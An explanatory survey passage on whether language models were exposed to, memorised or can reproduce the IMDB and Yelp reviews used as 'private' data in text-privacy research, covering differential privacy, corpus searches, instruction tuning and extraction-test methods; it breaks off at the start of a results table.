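# Language-model memorisation and privacy claims tested on IMDB and Yelp reviews

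## Review datasets, web-trained models and what "unseen" means for privacy

Text-privacy researchers look for ways to share text, or learn from it, without revealing who wrote it or what any one person wrote. They need to test their methods on real writing, but the writing that most needs protection, such as medical notes, is hard to share. Many therefore use public reviews of films from IMDB and of restaurants and other businesses from Yelp. They treat each review as secret, apply a privacy method to it, and measure what an attacker can still learn and how useful the output remains.

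Many recent methods use a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from a very large number of examples, mostly web pages. IMDB and Yelp reviews are also published on the web, so the model may have already trained on the reviews that a privacy test treats as secret. If it has, some privacy results still hold and others don't, and telling them apart requires being precise about what "seen" means.

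### The reviews

Andrew Maas and colleagues at Stanford released the standard IMDB set in 2011. According to its accompanying notes, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, it holds 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, each half positive and half negative, plus 50,000 without labels. Negative reviews gave at most 4 points out of 10, and positive ones at least 7. No film has more than 30 reviews, and no film appears in both the training and the test half. The makers kept the films apart so that a classifier could not score well by associating a character's name with good reviews. This precaution works for a classifier that learns only from the training half, but not for a model that has trained on IMDB's own pages, where both halves came from.

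The usual Yelp datasets come from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015), which drew them from 1,569,264 reviews in that year's Yelp Dataset Challenge. Yelp Polarity has 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews, labelled positive or negative. Yelp Full has 650,000 training and 50,000 test reviews, labelled with one to five stars. Yelp also offers a larger collection, the Yelp Open Dataset. Yelp (2017) described it as almost 5 million reviews by more than 1.1 million users, free for personal or educational use, and *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) gives a figure of nearly seven million reviews. In a privacy paper, "the Yelp dataset" can mean any of these or a small selection from one of them.

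Reviews suit privacy tests because they can carry two labels, a star rating and an author. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, kept the ten most prolific users from each site, which left 10,000 IMDB reviews and 15,729 from Yelp. If an anonymiser works well, a classifier can still tell from its output whether the reviewer liked the film, which shows that the text remains useful, but can't tell which of the ten users wrote it. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) uses Yelp reviews, mental-health blog posts and Enron emails as examples of sensitive personal writing, partly because each author wrote many texts.

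According to its notes, the 2011 IMDB release includes ratings and film URLs but not reviewers' names. Mattern and colleagues cite that release, so the names presumably came from elsewhere. *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025) uses a separate collection of 62,000 reviews by 62 authors. Finding the 2011 set in a model's training data therefore does not show that the author-labelled reviews are there too.

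*MAPLE* (2026), on generating synthetic private text, still describes IMDB as a standard benchmark. *Optimal Domain-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses Yelp reviews as the private dataset and Google's reviews of local businesses as the public one in its text experiments. Leaking a published film review does little harm, so the important question is whether a result on reviews would carry over to a hospital's records.

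### Pretraining, fine-tuning and held-out text

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and adjusting its parameters (internal numbers) when it predicts badly. *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2023) divides training into the usual two stages. Pretraining comes first and uses a very large public dataset. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular task with several passes over a much smaller dataset, which in privacy work is the private one.

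Kurakin and colleagues pretrained their own 8-billion-parameter model on roughly 400 billion tokens. They cut reviews off at 512 tokens, so the whole IMDB training half comes to less than 13 million tokens. Partly because of this difference in scale, the reviews could appear in the pretraining corpus more than once without anyone noticing, unless someone searched for them.

Experimenters call a test set "held-out" when they kept its reviews out of fine-tuning. An IMDB test review can meet that condition and still have been in the pretraining data. It is unseen only if it was absent from every stage of training.

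When a researcher tests privacy by fine-tuning a model on private reviews, the training set is the secret, so its exposure in pretraining threatens the privacy claim, while exposure of the test set threatens the accuracy figure. A conventional contamination check looks only for test questions that leaked into pretraining, so it misses exposed training reviews. Labels may leak along with the text, and Tong, Sun and Nguyen (2026), in *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models*, count the presence of either as contamination.

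Tong and colleagues also define a dataset's exposure score as the share of its texts that occur in the pretraining corpus. If 500 of the 50,000 labelled IMDB reviews occurred there, the score would be 0.01. That might be tolerable for an accuracy benchmark, but a privacy guarantee applies to every review, so a low score doesn't show that the guarantee holds for those 500.

### What differential privacy promises

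Differential privacy, or DP, limits how much any one record can affect what a procedure puts out. Take a procedure M that involves some randomness, and two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the closer the two probabilities must be, and the less an observer can infer about whether the record was in the data. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which Kurakin and colleagues set to one divided by the number of training examples. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called "pure".

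The definition does not specify what counts as a record. Kurakin and colleagues treat each whole review as one record, so a person who wrote many reviews gets weaker protection than the stated ε suggests, because removing all of that person's reviews means applying the inequality once for each. With pure DP and ten reviews, the permitted factor grows from e^ε to e^(10ε).

DP also comes in two forms, which differ in who adds the randomness. In central DP, a trusted party holds everybody's data and adds randomness to what it releases. In local DP, each person randomises their own data before handing it over, so nobody has to trust the collector. The comparison in local DP is between any two inputs a person might have submitted.

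Mattern and colleagues illustrate the local form with randomised response, an old survey technique. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 reviewers whether a business has ever paid them for a review. Each reviewer flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. A reviewer who took money says yes with probability 3/4, and one who did not says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. An outsider who gave a reviewer a 10% chance of having taken money could raise that estimate to at most 25% after hearing a yes.

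The survey can still estimate how many people took money. If 100 of the 1,000 did, about 300 will say yes. The analyst subtracts the 250 yes answers expected from the second coin and doubles the rest. The standard error of that estimate is about 27 people. A trusted party that held the true answers could publish the count with the same ε and an error of only about 1.3. Without a trusted party, the error is therefore about 20 times larger, even on a yes-or-no question.

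A strict local guarantee reduces usefulness far more for text. A rave about a film and a complaint about an oil change must be almost equally likely to produce any given output, so the output reveals very little about the original. Mattern and colleagues note that practitioners often get round this by accepting a larger ε than they would in the central form. Longer texts weaken the guarantee further, since a method that chooses its output word by word generally adds to the total ε with each word. The Yelp reviews in *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* average 116 tokens. At ε = 1 per token, a rewrite of that length has a total ε of 116, which allows the probabilities of getting the same output from two different reviews to differ by a factor of about 10^50. A bound that loose rules out almost nothing. This is one reason researchers also measure how well attacks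 on the output do, which they call empirical privacy.

### In the corpus, in the model, in someone's hands

People often say that a model "has seen" or "knows" a review, and the phrase can mean at least three things.

A review is exposed if it is in the pretraining corpus, which anyone with access to the corpus can check. A model has memorised the review if it retains something about it beyond what the model would have learned from similar reviews. The most direct definition of memorisation is counterfactual. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the change in a model's predictions that depends on whether the text was in its training data. Measuring that properly requires training models with and without the text, which takes a lot of compute.

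Extraction means getting training text out of a model, exactly or nearly. How hard this is depends on what the person attempting it already has. Xiong and colleagues distinguish "discoverable" from "extractable" text. Text is discoverable if a tester who has the original can give the model the opening and get the exact continuation. It is extractable if someone without the training data can construct a prompt that produces it. Reviewers worried about strangers recovering their text care mainly about whether it is extractable.

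If a text can be extracted from a model, the model has memorised it, and if the model has memorised it, at least one copy was in the training data. Neither inference works in reverse. A corpus can contain a review that leaves no measurable trace in the model; Xiong and colleagues report that models seldom memorise passages that occur only rarely in the training data. A model can also retain enough about a review to make it slightly more predictable, and so open to membership inference (deciding from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data), without reproducing it on request. One failed extraction attempt is weak evidence that a model has not memorised a text, because another prompt or a hundred more samples might succeed.

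A model can also reproduce text from a review without having memorised it. Given the words "the food was great and the service was", any competent model will probably finish the sentence as some real Yelp reviewer did, even if it never trained on that reviewer's text. Reviews are full of stock phrases, so a short match is weaker evidence of memorisation than it would be for a string of random digits.

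### The question in 2023, and the claims that depend on it

Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, proposed DP-Prompt, a method that asks a language model to paraphrase a private document, adds randomness to the model's choice of words, and releases the paraphrase in place of the original. They tested it on IMDB and Yelp reviews with ChatGPT and several open models. Their theorem assumes that the model has not been pretrained on the distribution the private documents come from. Later in the paper, they concede that the models may have been exposed to both review sets and that this assumption "may not hold".

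The researchers did not think it a major concern that the language models might have seen the reviews in training. They argued that no annotated paraphrases of these reviews were available for a model to learn from, and that a model that merely copied reviews would have done badly in their tests because an attacker would have recognised who wrote them. They added that older methods had the same weakness because they relied on word representations from web text.

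Kurakin and colleagues were more critical in the same year. Earlier work had fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on IMDB and other public datasets under DP, and they warned that overlap with GPT-2's pretraining data might invalidate the guarantees and exaggerate accuracy. *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) had already separated the question of privacy from that of usefulness. Privacy can be further divided into what a proof guarantees and what an attack measures. This gives three claims to check, and exposure affects each differently.

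The formal guarantee states that a procedure satisfies DP with a certain ε. Suppose a model is pretrained on a particular review, and a researcher then fine-tunes it at ε = 1 on a private dataset that includes the same review. The guarantee still holds for the fine-tuning step, since adding or removing the review there changes little. But the finished model might still reproduce the review because it learned it during pretraining. Once a review has appeared in the pretraining data, ε = 1 for fine-tuning therefore doesn't mean that the review is safe, whether or not anyone could actually recover the text. Recovery depends on memorisation and extraction. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini go beyond overlap and question whether training on scraped web data should count as privacy-preserving at all.

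Measured protection is the result of an actual attack, such as how often a classifier identifies the right author after rewriting. The result accurately describes the experiment whatever the model was trained on, but it might differ for documents the model had never seen, and the attack might not have been the right one to test. Utpala and colleagues reasonably argue that their test would catch wholesale copying. It would not necessarily catch an attacker who used a model that had memorised the original review to fill in what the paraphrase left out.

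Usefulness is typically measured as the accuracy of a classifier that has learned from the protected text or that reads it. Pretraining can raise this accuracy even if the corpus contains many similar reviews rather than the exact ones. *InvisibleInk* (2025), which presents a method for generating private text, explains that it avoids IMDB as a benchmark because models can already write good reviews of that kind unaided. *ContinuousBench* (2026) reports that accuracy on Yelp Polarity differs by only 3.0 percentage points between no training and training on the real reviews. Synthetic reviews made with and without DP give accuracies within 0.4 points of each other. A private method could therefore teach the classifier nothing and still finish within three points of the real data. Deleting the exact reviews from the pretraining corpus would repair the premise of the formal guarantee, but it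 would hardly change these accuracy figures, because so many similar reviews would remain.

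## Searching training corpora for IMDB and Yelp reviews

The most direct way to check whether a model was exposed to a review is to search its pretraining corpus, but few developers let outsiders do that. OpenAI has never released the corpus of GPT-2, the model used in much of the early work on private synthetic reviews, so Kurakin and colleagues used a list of websites and a public imitation of the corpus.

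### The reviews in GPT-2's corpus

OpenAI built WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and published a list of the sites that contributed the most pages. Kurakin and colleagues found 183,080 pages listed for IMDB and 36,188 for Yelp, and they took these counts alone as evidence that GPT-2 had trained on parts of both review datasets.

The counts show that OpenAI collected pages from IMDB and Yelp, but not which reviews were on those pages. It goes too far to conclude that the training data included the reviews in the research datasets, especially for Yelp. An IMDB page can be a cast list or an actor's biography, and a Yelp page can consist of opening hours and a few reviews that aren't in any research dataset. However, a single page of reviews can also contain many that are in one.

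For their second check, Kurakin and colleagues compared the IMDB dataset with a subset of OpenWebText, which other researchers built from public information to reproduce WebText. They found 136 distinct IMDB reviews in it, from both the training and test halves. That is 0.27% of the 50,000 labelled reviews, an exposure score of 0.0027. The true figure for WebText could be higher, because they searched only part of OpenWebText, or lower, because OpenWebText may contain pages that OpenAI never collected. They report no such comparison for Yelp.

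Kurakin and colleagues also traced one review by hand. The 52nd review in the test half begins "In the eighties, Savage Steve Holland put out three movies". It was the second review on IMDB's page for the film, and a Reddit user had linked to that page in 2017, two years before OpenAI built WebText. GPT-2 therefore probably trained on the review, though it may not have memorised it. Kurakin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say what percentage of the IMDB dataset is in WebText without access to WebText.

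### Finding shared passages and cutting them out

Comparing each review with each page of a large corpus would take far too long, so Kurakin and colleagues used a suffix array, which works like a very detailed index.

A suffix is everything from a given word to the end of a text, so "the food was the best" has five suffixes, one starting at each word. In alphabetical order they are "best", "food was the best", "the best", "the food was the best" and "was the best". The suffix array lists their starting positions in that order: 5, 2, 4, 1, 3. The two occurrences of "the", at positions 4 and 1, are next to each other in the list. Repeats of a longer passage are also grouped together, however far apart they are in the text. To look up a phrase, a program checks the middle entry, discards the half of the list that can't contain the phrase, and repeats with the other half. Even with a trillion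 entries, this takes only about 40 steps.

Kurakin and colleagues used the method to clean their model's pretraining corpus, The Pile, a large public collection of text from many sources. They tokenised The Pile, IMDB, Yelp and AG News (a set of news articles) and built a suffix array for each. They then removed from The Pile every run of 50 or more tokens that also occurred in any of the other three, turned the remaining tokens back into text and pretrained on it. The resulting model could still generate synthetic reviews good enough to train classifiers.

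They call this "stronger" than removing the datasets from The Pile, and in one respect it is, because it also removes reviews copied into blogs and long passages quoted in forums.

The threshold of 50 tokens, a little under 40 words, is a compromise. Two reviewers will almost never write the same 40 words independently, so the method correctly leaves stock phrases in place. But a review shorter than 50 tokens can't match on its own, however many copies the corpus contains, and some Yelp reviews are that short. The method also misses a copy with one word changed in every 40. If a copy differs from the original only near the beginning, the method removes the long matching part and leaves the opening. Kurakin and colleagues also did not remove repeats within The Pile, so a short review that occurred there 20 times would still occur 20 times.

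A match can also be misleading. If a review and an unrelated website quote the same song lyrics, they share a long run of tokens even though the review itself is not in the corpus. Such matches do little harm when cleaning a corpus, because they only cause some extra text to be removed, but they can inflate a count. Kurakin and colleagues found the 136 IMDB reviews with the same approach, presumably using the same threshold, and checked only a few by eye, so some of the others might share only a quotation with the corpus.

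### A search that found no Yelp reviews

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs*, searched a different corpus and found nothing. Their system, CTCL, generates synthetic text with a 140-million-parameter model. They trained the model on SlimPajama, a public corpus, then fine-tuned it on the private data with differential privacy. One of their five private datasets consists of Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars.

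To check for exposure, they searched an index of RedPajama, a larger corpus that contains all of SlimPajama. They report no overlap with any of the five datasets. Searching the larger corpus was sound, because a review that is absent from RedPajama must also be absent from SlimPajama.

This doesn't contradict the earlier audit, because the 136 reviews Kurakin and colleagues found were from IMDB, which Tan and colleagues did not test. The only evidence connecting Yelp with GPT-2's corpus is a count of pages. WebText and RedPajama also come from different selections of web pages, so a review could easily be in one and not the other.

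Tan and colleagues don't report how many reviews they looked up or the length of text they tried to match, so it is unclear how much their negative result rules out. If they had looked up 300 random reviews and found none, up to about 1% of the reviews could still be in the corpus, or 5,600 of the 560,000 training reviews in Yelp Polarity.

Formatting could also hide a match. The IMDB files contain HTML line-break tags, and the standard Yelp files write line breaks as `\n`. Corpus builders normally remove these codes. A search for a whole multi-paragraph review copied from these files would then find nothing, even if the corpus contained every word of it. Searching for shorter runs of text, as Kurakin and colleagues did, mostly avoids this problem, because a run within a long paragraph will still match.

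The search also covered only one of the corpora involved. Tan and colleagues built their generator from BART-base, an older model with its own pretraining data. To measure how useful the synthetic Yelp reviews were, they fine-tuned another pretrained model, RoBERTa-base, as the classifier. A Yelp review missing from RedPajama could still have been in either model's pretraining data, which would matter for privacy in the case of BART, the basis of the generator, and for the accuracy figure in the case of RoBERTa. For one of the other datasets, a set of medical abstracts, they had better evidence than a search, because the abstracts were newer than the corpus.

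### Why the big surveys leave reviews out

Several groups have searched open corpora for test data on a much larger scale, but they haven't settled the matter for IMDB and Yelp because they mostly looked for other things.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four corpora, The Pile, RedPajama, OSCAR and C4, for 82 evaluation datasets. OSCAR and C4 come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers included only datasets whose examples have at least two parts, such as a pair of sentences to compare. They excluded sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative, because its examples are single texts that may appear on the web anyway. Finding one in a corpus would not show that the corpus contained a copy of the dataset.

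This was a reasonable decision for a study of benchmarks, because benchmark makers worry mainly about leaked answers, and a review on IMDB's own site is not an answer key. The distinction hardly matters for privacy, because a model trains on the same words whether they came from IMDB's website or from a copy of the research dataset. The survey therefore left out the kind of overlap that privacy researchers most need to know about.

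The closest dataset in its results is a set of Amazon product reviews. Of the test examples, 1.48% turned up in The Pile, 2.06% in RedPajama and 2.28% in C4. The researchers counted an example if all its parts occurred in the same document, in any order, so a short review with a title like "Great product" could match by accident. They describe their figures as upper bounds on exact matches. Still, the figures make it plausible that a few reviews in every hundred get into a general web corpus, including the one where Tan and colleagues found no Yelp reviews.

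The same survey reports a 0.00% match rate in all four corpora for the film and restaurant portions of SubjQA, a set of questions about customer reviews. The corpora could still contain all of these reviews, because a document counted as a match only if it included the question along with the review.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an earlier study of C4, ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, which solves part of the formatting problem. It also separated cases where the corpus contained only the text from those where it contained both the text and its label. A test set is no longer suitable for measuring accuracy if its labels are in the corpus. The researchers found no cases that came from people hosting whole datasets on the web.

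*Dolma* (2024) reports such cases in a later corpus, an open collection of three trillion tokens that includes computer code from GitHub, where programmers often store datasets next to their code. The corpus contained six test sets in full and more than 90% of several others. Many of these were in the code portion. IMDB and Yelp are not among the test sets that the paper singles out. But IMDB is a standard exercise in programming courses, so some public repository very likely contains a copy, and such a copy would normally include the labels.

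*Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a tool for exact searches of even larger corpora and uses it to work out how test questions get into them. Some benchmarks took their questions from the web. In other cases, someone reused a benchmark's questions in a new benchmark or online quiz, or printed one as an example in a blog or paper. Film reviews could enter these corpora in all these ways. Tutorials tend to print the same few reviews as examples, so those could occur far more often than the rest.

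*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero et al., 2024) summarises a public database of 566 reports from 23 contributors, covering 91 datasets. IMDB and Yelp are missing from its table of open corpora, but both appear in its table of models under GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training corpora OpenAI has not released.

The database has positive reports for models whose training data outsiders can't search, but none for the publicly searchable corpora. This is most likely because contributors looked for different things in the two cases. *What's In My Big Data?* covered many of the datasets in the table of corpora but left out sentiment analysis. For closed models, outsiders have to infer exposure from what the model writes or the probabilities it assigns, which is a different kind of evidence from a corpus search. Sainz and colleagues warn that the reports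 in their database are hard to compare.

### Instruction tuning as a second route

A model can train on the reviews even if its pretraining corpus contains none of them. After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model on many existing datasets rewritten as instructions and answers, which is called instruction tuning. They might pair an IMDB review with the question "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" and use the dataset's label as the answer. The developers list the datasets they used, so no search is necessary for this stage.

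Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, introduced FLAN, a Google model they tuned on 62 datasets, including IMDB and Yelp. They used at most 30,000 training examples from each dataset. IMDB has only 25,000, so nearly all of them were eligible. For Yelp Polarity, 30,000 is about 5% of the training reviews. They kept the labelled test sets for evaluation and tuned FLAN on reviews and labels from the training sets, which most privacy experiments treat as secret.

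In this setting, a model learns different things from a review depending on whether the review is in the input or the target. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) built a similar model, T0, and explain in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that it is never trained to generate its input. If the input is a review and the target is the word "positive", T0 is trained to produce the label but gets no direct training in producing the review.

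Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset, and up to three of them reverse the task. For sentiment data, some templates ask the model to write a film review. The real review is then the target, and the model is trained to produce it token by token. Both FLAN and T0 cut targets off at 256 tokens, so the model would be trained to produce only the opening of a long review.

FLAN was probably not trained on any one review many times. Its tuning lasted 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens, spread across some 60 datasets. At that rate it would have made at most a few passes through the IMDB reviews, and only a minority of those passes would have used a reversed template. Instruction tuning therefore makes it almost certain that a model was exposed to the reviews, but it does not make memorisation likely.

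Wei and colleagues also tested FLAN on unfamiliar kinds of task by tuning separate versions with whole groups of datasets left out. The version tuned without sentiment data still averaged 94.1% on IMDB and 97.8% on Yelp, up from 76.9% and 84.7% before any instruction tuning. A model can evidently label reviews very well without being tuned on labelled reviews, so high accuracy is poor evidence that the dataset was in its training data. The scores don't rule out that the reviews were in the pretraining corpus, either. Wei and colleagues checked for overlap with that corpus only for datasets that the developers of GPT-3 had also used, which don't include IMDB or Yelp.

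*Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting* (2022) lists IMDB among T0's training tasks. Webson and colleagues also included some reversed tasks in the training mixture. They checked that their held-out test tasks had not leaked into the pretraining corpus, but sentiment analysis was not one of those tasks.

Flan-T5 is a family of open models, some small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so it appeals to researchers who want to rewrite private text without sending it to a company. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Flan Collection* that its training mixture includes the original FLAN datasets, the collection of prompts behind T0, and Super-Natural Instructions. According to *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2023), the mixture has 1,836 tasks, 1,554 of them from Super-Natural Instructions. *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024)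 lists IMDB and Yelp among the datasets it sampled from the published FLAN collection.

Flan-T5's training mixture also includes reversed tasks, in which the model learns to write the texts in these datasets rather than label them. When Longpre and colleagues left these tasks out, a 3-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 50.3 to 41.7. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep including them.

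Anyone testing a privacy method by having Flan-T5 rewrite reviews from the IMDB training half should assume that the model has already trained on those reviews. Removing them from the pretraining corpus would not change that. Utpala, Hooker and Chen's point about the lack of annotated paraphrases still holds, because the FLAN templates that Wei and colleagues describe for sentiment data are for labelling or writing reviews, not paraphrasing them.

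### What developers of closed models disclose

The list of websites OpenAI published for GPT-2 is more informative than many later disclosures. For example, Wei and colleagues describe the pretraining data of the model behind FLAN as web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia, so a reader can't tell whether the data included IMDB or Yelp.

Some developers search their own corpora for test data and publish the results. Sainz and colleagues note that GPT-3's developers looked for shared runs of 13 words and GPT-4's for shared runs of 50 characters. These checks are useful for the benchmarks a company chooses to report, but they don't help a privacy researcher who uses a different dataset, because outsiders can't run the search themselves.

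Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, although they have until August 2027 to do so for models that were already on the market. In the European Commission's template, companies list the web domains that supplied the most scraped text, generally the top 10%. IMDB and Yelp are large sites and could well appear on such a list.

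If a developer's list of training sources includes IMDB or Yelp, researchers will know that the company took pages from the site, but not which reviews were on those pages. That is roughly what they know about GPT-2 from OpenAI's list. If a site is missing from the list, its reviews could still have reached the model through a GitHub copy of the dataset or through instruction tuning.

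## Testing whether models can reproduce text they were trained on

If a review is in a model's training corpus, the model was exposed to it but may not have retained any of it. The most direct way to test for retention is to try to make the model reproduce the review. This also works, to a limited extent, on models whose corpora outsiders can't search, and in 2023 two researchers tried it on GPT-4 with reviews from IMDB and Yelp. Their results are easy to misread without knowing how such tests work and what makes them succeed.

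### Prefix and continuation

The tester splits a training text in two, gives the model the first part (the prefix) and compares the output with the real continuation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain s directly after some string p of k tokens, and the model outputs s when prompted with p under greedy decoding. In greedy decoding the model always picks the token it rates most probable, so the same prompt always gives the same output. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

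Carlini and colleagues required a model's output to match the training text for 50 tokens after a prompt of at least 50 tokens from that text. Many reviews are barely long enough for this test, and the tester would already need about half of the review to run it.

An exact-match test also misses a leak if the model writes "film" where the reviewer wrote "movie", even though the output reveals almost everything the reviewer said. Some researchers therefore accept near-exact matches, such as continuations that differ from the original by at most five tokens. This catches more leaks but also counts more coincidental matches as memorisation.

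### One attempt or many

Greedy decoding gives a single yes or no. Most people use models that choose each token partly at random, and they can ask more than once. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure the chance of getting the text at least once. If a single sample reproduces the continuation with probability q, then n independent samples produce it at least once with probability

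1 − (1 − q)^n.

They call a text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this chance is at least p.

One of their examples shows how much the greedy test can miss. They gave Pythia 12B, an open model, the first 50 tokens of a training passage. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens but got the 37th wrong, because the correct token was only the second most probable, and the output then drifted from the original. With the correct 37th token in place, the most probable token would have been correct at every later step. The greedy test counts this passage as not extractable. But when the model sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance (q = 0.162) of producing the whole continuation. At that rate, ten samples have an 83% chance of including it, and 17 samples have a 95% chance.

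The tester can calculate q without drawing samples, by feeding the model the true text and multiplying together the probabilities it gives to the 50 correct tokens. A q of 16.2% corresponds to an average probability of about 96% per token. At 90% per token, q would be only 0.5%, and an attacker would need about 580 samples for a 95% chance of success.

The attacker also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Hayes and colleagues point out that a criminal can check a guessed card number elsewhere. An attacker usually can't check a guess at the second half of a private letter, so 17 plausible endings may be much less useful than one would expect from the 95%.

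### Text the model could have guessed

A model can sometimes complete a text it was not trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that a successful completion is evidence of memorisation only if the model does much worse on comparable text from outside its training data.

Their most extreme example is a prompt that contains a passage and an instruction to repeat it. A capable model will do so whether or not it trained on the passage. DP-Prompt, Utpala and colleagues' paraphrasing method, has the same problem because its prompt contains the whole review. If the reviewer's exact words turn up in the paraphrase, the model probably copied them from the prompt, so they aren't evidence that it had memorised the review.

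In a more realistic test, Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the training cutoff of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 5,000 from entries dated after it. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and used greedy decoding. It produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the older passages and about 1.84% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could have been ordinary prediction. When they required 50 tokens to match, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% comes from a single match, in a passage that turned out to be in the training data after all.

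They also turned the comparison into a formal test, which would be easy to apply to reviews. A tester would collect 1,000 reviews posted after the model's training ended, from the same site and of similar length to the reviews in question. The tester would compute the probability that the model gives to the real continuation of each new review, and use the tenth-highest value as a threshold. An older review would count as memorised only if it scored above the threshold. If the model had never seen the older review, and it was otherwise comparable to the new ones, the chance of wrongly counting it as memorised would be at most 10 in 1,001.

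The new texts must not repeat text from the training data, which is hard to ensure. One of the recent novels that Cooper and colleagues used for comparison repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which is certainly in the training data. A new film review could likewise quote famous dialogue or paste in the studio's plot summary. Such copied text raises the threshold, which makes the test more cautious.

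The threshold may miss memorised text and may include text that is impossible to extract in practice. Llama 3.1 70B gave 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than it gave any comparable passage in a newer novel by the same author, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. For text right at the threshold, an attacker would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts. Cooper and colleagues now reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes both tests.

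An attack with a realistic number of attempts will miss text that the model produces once in 10^21 tries, so a privacy test can show strong protection while the model retains most of a document. Pure differential privacy would limit even probabilities this small, but a guarantee for fine-tuning doesn't cover what the model learned in pretraining.

### Size, repetition and prefix length

The basic patterns have been known since 2022, when Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models. These were trained on The Pile, and the largest had 6 billion parameters. The researchers found three regularities:

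- Within the family, a model ten times larger reproduced about 19 percentage points more of the test passages.
- The more often a passage occurred in the training data, the more likely the model was to reproduce it.
- The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages from a 50-token prefix and 65% from a 450-token prefix.

These percentages are much higher than they would be for ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately filled their sample with passages that occurred many times. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of The Pile as a whole. They also ran an early version of the matched comparison, in which GPT-2, trained on a different corpus, completed about 6% of the same passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

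Newer work confirms that larger models memorise more than smaller ones in the same family, but knowing that a model is large and recent isn't enough to tell whether it memorises a lot. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) gave 20 open models from six families 32-token prefixes and tested whether they reproduced the next 32 tokens. The share of passages reproduced rose steadily with size in each family, but differed by a factor of up to 100 between families. StarCoder, trained on computer code, had the highest rate at nearly 10%. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, although it is more capable, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training corpus.

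How much a model memorises also depends on the kind of text. About 74% of what Pythia 12B had memorised in the sample was code or similarly rigid text, and under 9% was ordinary prose. Reviews are ordinary prose, so a memorisation rate averaged over a whole corpus probably overstates how many of them a model can reproduce. The share of prose was larger in the bigger Pythia models, though, and was only 5.5% at 1 billion parameters.

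In a privacy system, the review usually comes after instructions or other text, whereas extraction tests normally start directly with the prefix. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of preceding text, using 50,000 samples of general web text. They put a related or unrelated document before each prefix and compared the probability of the true continuation with and without it. The added document more often lowered the number of extractable texts than raised it, but some texts were extractable only with it. It made much less difference with 128-token prefixes than with 32-token ones. The study counts a text as extractable even if the model would reproduce it only about once in nine million attempts, so few attackers could exploit the borderline cases, where the added document mattered most. Texts far above this cut-off almost never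 changed status, so putting instructions before a strongly memorised review is unlikely to protect it.

### What models reproduce in ordinary use

Extraction tests measure what a model can reproduce when someone supplies part of the original. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) also measured how often models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it. They used models whose training data is fully public, so they could check each output against all of it. The three models were Comma, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on openly licensed text; DFM Decoder, which other developers made by training Comma further, mainly on Danish; and OLMo 3 32B.

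For the extraction test, they drew 1,000 training documents from each corpus, prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each and took ten samples per prompt. They then counted how often the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly, and grouped the results by how many times the full 100-token passage occurred in the corpus. The number of prompts is in brackets.

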